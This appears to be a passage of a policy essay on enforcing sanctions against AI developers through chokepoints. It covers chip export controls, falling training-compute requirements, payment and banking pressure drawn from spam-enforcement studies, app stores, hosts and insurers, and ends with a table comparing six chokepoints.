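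The Chip Security Act may also permit checks that are too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the inspection date can arrange for the right chips to be on site. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is renting the chip, so customer checks are needed too.

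### Whether governments will keep using the chokepoint

A chokepoint keeps sanctions binding only while the governments that control it want to use it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says the United States could enforce its technology controls strictly or bargain with them, but that a middle path is more likely. The US government has already allowed some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, though the company has since stopped making them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

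The companies at the chokepoint also lose money when governments restrict their sales. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML could seek permission to service restricted machines there instead of being banned outright. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from less advanced chips sold in China. China can also retaliate, since it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many electronics.

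None of these controls was designed to punish a developer that skips safety tests. A president willing to defend a ban on chips for China might not want to use the same power against an American company, or might use it against one just because it had annoyed him.

### Training with less computing power

Even a well-enforced chokepoint on computing power loses force as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall about sixfold a year, somewhat faster than earlier work had found. The paper puts many different tests on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

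If a model needs 10^26 operations today, an equally capable one trained t years later needs

10^26 / 6^t

After two years that is 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. Because the rate is uncertain, the table also shows a slower rate. The last column gives the number of H100s that could finish the job in 100 days at 40% of their top speed.

| Years later | Operations at threefold a year | Operations at sixfold a year | H100s needed at sixfold |
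|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

A group that needs 29,000 chips has to deal with a large cloud provider or build a data centre that satellites can see. One that needs 800 could use a small provider or a single smuggled batch.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that most of the Claude models released this year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Horinger could perform that many in about five weeks at the same 40% of top speed if Huawei gave the whole site to one job. The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 therefore doesn't stop a Chinese developer from training on that scale.

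Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. If the computing power needed for the same abilities falls sixfold a year, a tenfold lower threshold would keep covering them for only about 15 months longer.

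On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covered only most of the models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

Regulators could instead set limits based on what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks, including that pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns later. Limits based on capability would also be harder for a cloud provider to enforce, because it can count a customer's chips but can't measure the customer's model from outside.

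### Why scarce chips still matter

Efficiency gains let a sanctioned developer do more with its old hardware, but its rivals can apply the same methods to far more new hardware. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A developer that could buy no new chips for two years would see its share of that capacity fall to about a tenth of what it was (3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 11), even if every chip it owned kept working. It could train better models than before, but they probably wouldn't compete with the best.

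Developers also use their chips for more than training the final model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Researchers need chips to try out ideas, most of which never reach a finished model, and the company needs many more to answer customers' requests. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If AI systems do more of that research, a developer without chips will also lose the labor those systems provide.

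The table may also overstate how easily a small group could follow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. A group with 800 chips might therefore get less than the 36-fold saving after two years, and it would first have to learn methods that the leading companies keep secret.

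Being cut off from chips can ruin a company that depends on selling the best model to millions of people, because a base abroad is of little use to it without chips. But a criminal group that wants one model able to find software flaws needs neither customers nor a frontier model. It can wait until training such a model becomes cheap, or download one that someone else has published, so a ban on chips does little more than delay it.

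## Whether banks, payment firms and hosting companies can enforce a sanction

A criminal group may not need many chips, but to sell anything it needs a website and a way to take money. Lawful AI companies depend on more outsiders, including app stores, investors and insurers. These businesses are intermediaries between a company and its customers or its money. An overseer that can't reach a developer may still be able to make an intermediary cut the developer off. Some of the best evidence on how well this works concerns people who sold fake goods by email.

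### Following spam to the bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the sale of medicines, replica watches and pirated software from the spam email to the seller's bank. They collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam. Their software visited the sites and grouped pages that looked alike to help identify the business running each shop. They then placed more than 100 orders and identified the banks that received the money.

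One email led to an online shop called Pharmacy Express. A Russian company had registered its web address, and the site's servers were in China and Brazil. The payment page came from Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later. An overseer could have tried to disrupt the business at any of these points.

Several of these services were concentrated in a few companies. A single Russian registrar (a company that sells web addresses) had supplied almost 40% of the addresses, and three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each shop rather than by sales. The banks stood out mainly because they were hard to replace.

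| Service | Substitutes | Time and cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | About 900 accredited registrars | Minutes, and often less than $1 |
| Hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hacked computers | Almost immediate, from about $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints |
| Card payments | Few banks that knowingly accept such risky sellers | At least five days and often weeks, plus fees |

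Changing banks can also cost a seller money it has already earned. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for up to 180 days to cover refunds, and may keep that money if they close the account. A shop that takes $20,000 a day loses about $830 in sales if it loses its web address for an hour. If it needs three weeks to find a new bank, it loses $420,000 in sales and perhaps another $360,000 held by the old bank. In the formula, closing the account therefore raises c, the cost of moving, far more than taking away the address does.

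### What happened after complaints to Visa

Some of the same researchers soon tested the idea. Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and owners of well-known brands began buying from the shops to find out which bank accounts the shops used. They then complained to the card networks, which could fine a bank that kept an account open. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 of the businesses behind these shops for two years and made 429 successful purchases.

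Accounts that drew a complaint usually disappeared within a month. In 69% of those cases, the researchers' next purchase from the business went through a different bank, compared with 45% when an account disappeared without a known complaint. The researchers could not buy from the business again in 21% of cases with a complaint and 18% of cases without a known one. A single complaint therefore seldom closed a business, though it often forced an expensive move to another bank.

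Persistent complaints seem to have worked better. One large software maker pursued every seller of pirated software it could find, then complained about their new accounts too. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 were followed by purchases no longer working, and a participant in a Russian-language forum announced that all such businesses had closed. But the numbers are small, and a Latvian bank that several of the sellers used collapsed at about the same time. Two sellers kept their banks by no longer selling the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about fakes of that brand.

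Online pharmacies were harder to close. Some demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, but this also drove away customers, and one marketer reported that only about 10% of his orders went through. Others disguised their sales with false category codes. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics. A software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin reportedly failed, although cryptocurrency is easier to use today.

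An overseer has to shut down the target's accounts and web addresses faster than the target can replace them, which is feasible for bank accounts but nearly impossible for web addresses.

### How dollar sanctions reach foreign banks

Governments can put much heavier pressure on banks than a brand owner can. When a Turkish bank sends dollars to a supplier in Vietnam, the payment usually passes through an account at a bank in the United States. The US government can punish the Turkish bank if the payment breaks American law. It can also forbid American banks to hold accounts for a foreign bank that deals with someone under sanctions, even if those dealings never involve dollars.

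In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. New York's bank regulator also barred it from handling some dollar payments there for a year. A foreign bank that earns $5 million a year from an AI developer and $500 million from dollar business would drop the developer if it had to choose between them. A sanction that threatens access to dollar payments lowers W at nearly every bank at once.

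A US sanction can also affect an individual who lives abroad. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. He told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that some banks outside the United States also close the accounts of people under US sanctions. If the US government sanctioned a researcher who had moved to a foreign lab, the new employer might struggle even to pay them.

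The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of pressure weaponized interdependence. A government can use a network this way if most traffic passes through one or a few hubs, the government has physical or legal control over those hubs, and its own laws and agencies let it use that control. It can then watch what others do, cut them off, or both.

The main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between about 11,000 financial institutions. In 2012, under American pressure, the EU banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and Iran later made regaining access to the network a priority in the nuclear talks. In 2018 the United States wanted the banks removed again, but the EU resisted. SWIFT removed them, though it said publicly that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system.

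A government with a hub in its territory also needs suitable laws to cut others off from it. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through the United States, which has used this for surveillance. But when Farrell and Newman wrote, the US government had few legal means of making internet companies cut off other countries. Oil has no hub, because buyers can turn to many sellers. Published AI models are closer to oil, since anyone with a copy can put it on another site.

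### Whether Europe is building alternatives

Farrell and Newman also warn that a government can gradually lose this power by using it. Others stay in a network only while they lose less by staying than by leaving. After the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, China began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Allies could weaken American power more than rivals could, because European countries already host some of the hubs and could set up others.

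The European Commission was already moving in this direction before the American order against Anthropic in June 2026, which seemed likely to push Europeans the same way. Nolan reports that the Commission announced its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. The plan aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry its strong European sovereignty standard.

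The Commission took a more concrete step on 30 July, when it invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Together they would more than double the EU's computing power for AI. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026), the EU and its member states are meant to provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, but only about €1 billion was committed at the time. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening.

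By the end of July, Europe had a tender and a little money, but no new capacity on this scale. It already funds 19 smaller AI centres attached to its supercomputers, and some governments have replaced Microsoft products in their offices. The planned sites would make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies, but they would still run on American chips, so the US government could refuse to license the next delivery.

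### App stores and model hosts

Apple and Google control most app distribution on phones, so an overseer that cannot reach a developer can ask them to block its app. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek was unlawfully sending German users' data to China. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so she reported its app to Apple and Google and asked them to consider blocking it.

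Removing an app from the app stores is a limited sanction. When new downloads of DeepSeek's app stopped in South Korea for about two months in early 2025, people who already had it could keep using it, and anyone could visit the website. DeepSeek still changed some of its privacy practices before the app returned. A start-up that finds most of its customers through the app stores would lose much more from a removal.

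App store owners may also hesitate to punish a powerful company. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and its chatbot Grok from their stores after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Both apps stayed, but X had begun to restrict the feature by then, so Apple and Google may have thought removal unnecessary.

Companies that host models can act quickly, but not against copies that users have already downloaded. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a text model that its creator trained on an extremist internet forum.

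### Payment firms, investors and insurers

Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025, even though it had restricted models of real people under pressure from payment companies. It kept operating by using other payment methods, including cryptocurrency. Losing card payments would hurt a company that sells subscriptions to the public. It would do less harm to a developer whose largest customers pay by bank transfer, and none to someone who publishes a model for free.

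Investors can stop funding a developer, but they usually want to protect their investment, as OpenAI's investors did when they backed Sam Altman against the board. The Manus investors who helped carry out China's order had business in China to protect. An overseer can expect investors to help mainly when they need something from the overseer.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Such exclusions would protect the insurers but not enforce a sanction, because they apply to a type of risk and so treat a careful developer much like a careless one. An insurer could instead charge less to companies that pass a safety audit.

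Insurers would have more power if the law required developers to carry insurance, as it does drivers. They could then keep a developer out of the market by refusing to cover it. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 includes such a requirement, and a rich company can set aside its own money to pay claims.

### Punishment without a hearing

Intermediaries often have little reason to find out whether a customer is guilty. Suppose a payment firm earns $30,000 a year from an AI start-up and thinks there is a 5% chance that the start-up is breaking a rule, which would cost the firm $1 million in fines. The expected fine is $50,000, so the firm closes the account. If it does the same to 20 similar start-ups, it will drop about 19 innocent ones and one offender. Larger fines make it profitable to drop customers who are even less likely to be guilty.

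In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables. No court had convicted the organisation of anything. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue. Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local payment company to restore the service, but not until April 2013.

Mastercard keeps a shared list of sellers whose accounts banks have closed for reasons such as fraud or excessive refunds, and other banks must check it before they open an account for a seller. An entry lasts five years, and a seller who disputes it generally has to persuade the bank that made it. A register of dismissed researchers would have the same weakness if it recorded only the employer's version.

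The law gives some protection. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to explain removals, and requires all but the smallest online platforms to handle complaints about them. These duties apply to app stores but not to card networks. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. The case concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group. A government can still order an intermediary to enforce a valid law, and an intermediary can still drop a customer on its own initiative.

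An overseer could reduce the danger by naming the target and the breach in a public order, so that intermediaries don't have to guess. The target could then challenge the order in court, and intermediaries would have less reason to drop similar companies as a precaution.

### Six chokepoints compared

The table compares the main points where an overseer might enforce a sanction on an AI company or its staff. The times are rough estimates and depend on how much the target needs. A start-up may be able to rent 100 chips elsewhere within a day, while a frontier developer could spend years replacing its data centres.

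| Chokepoint | How many substitutes exist? | How fast can the target get them? | Can the overseer reach them? | Is evasion visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Several rival labs for well-known researchers, fewer for junior staff | Days to months, or up to a year with a British non-compete | Rarely, because employers don't control rivals and AI has no shared register | Usually for senior staff, whose moves make news |
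| Chips | Very few at the frontier | Weeks for a smuggled batch, years for a new supply chain | Yes, if the United States and its allies cooperate | Large data centres are visible, but smuggling and rentals are harder to spot |
| Cloud services | Many for small jobs, few for frontier training | Hours for small jobs, months or years for large ones | American providers directly, foreign ones partly through their need for chips | Only if providers check customers and share records |
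| Payments | Many banks, but few for risky sellers, and two main card networks | Days to weeks | Often, through card networks and access to the dollar | Test purchases reveal the bank, though false codes can hide the business |
| Hosts | Thousands | Minutes to hours | Large hosts yes, small foreign ones often not | Public copies are visible, private ones are not |
| Market access | Other countries' markets, but no second EU or United States | At once for existing foreign sales, years to replace a large market | Yes, within its own territory | Open sales are visible, but use through a VPN is harder to see |
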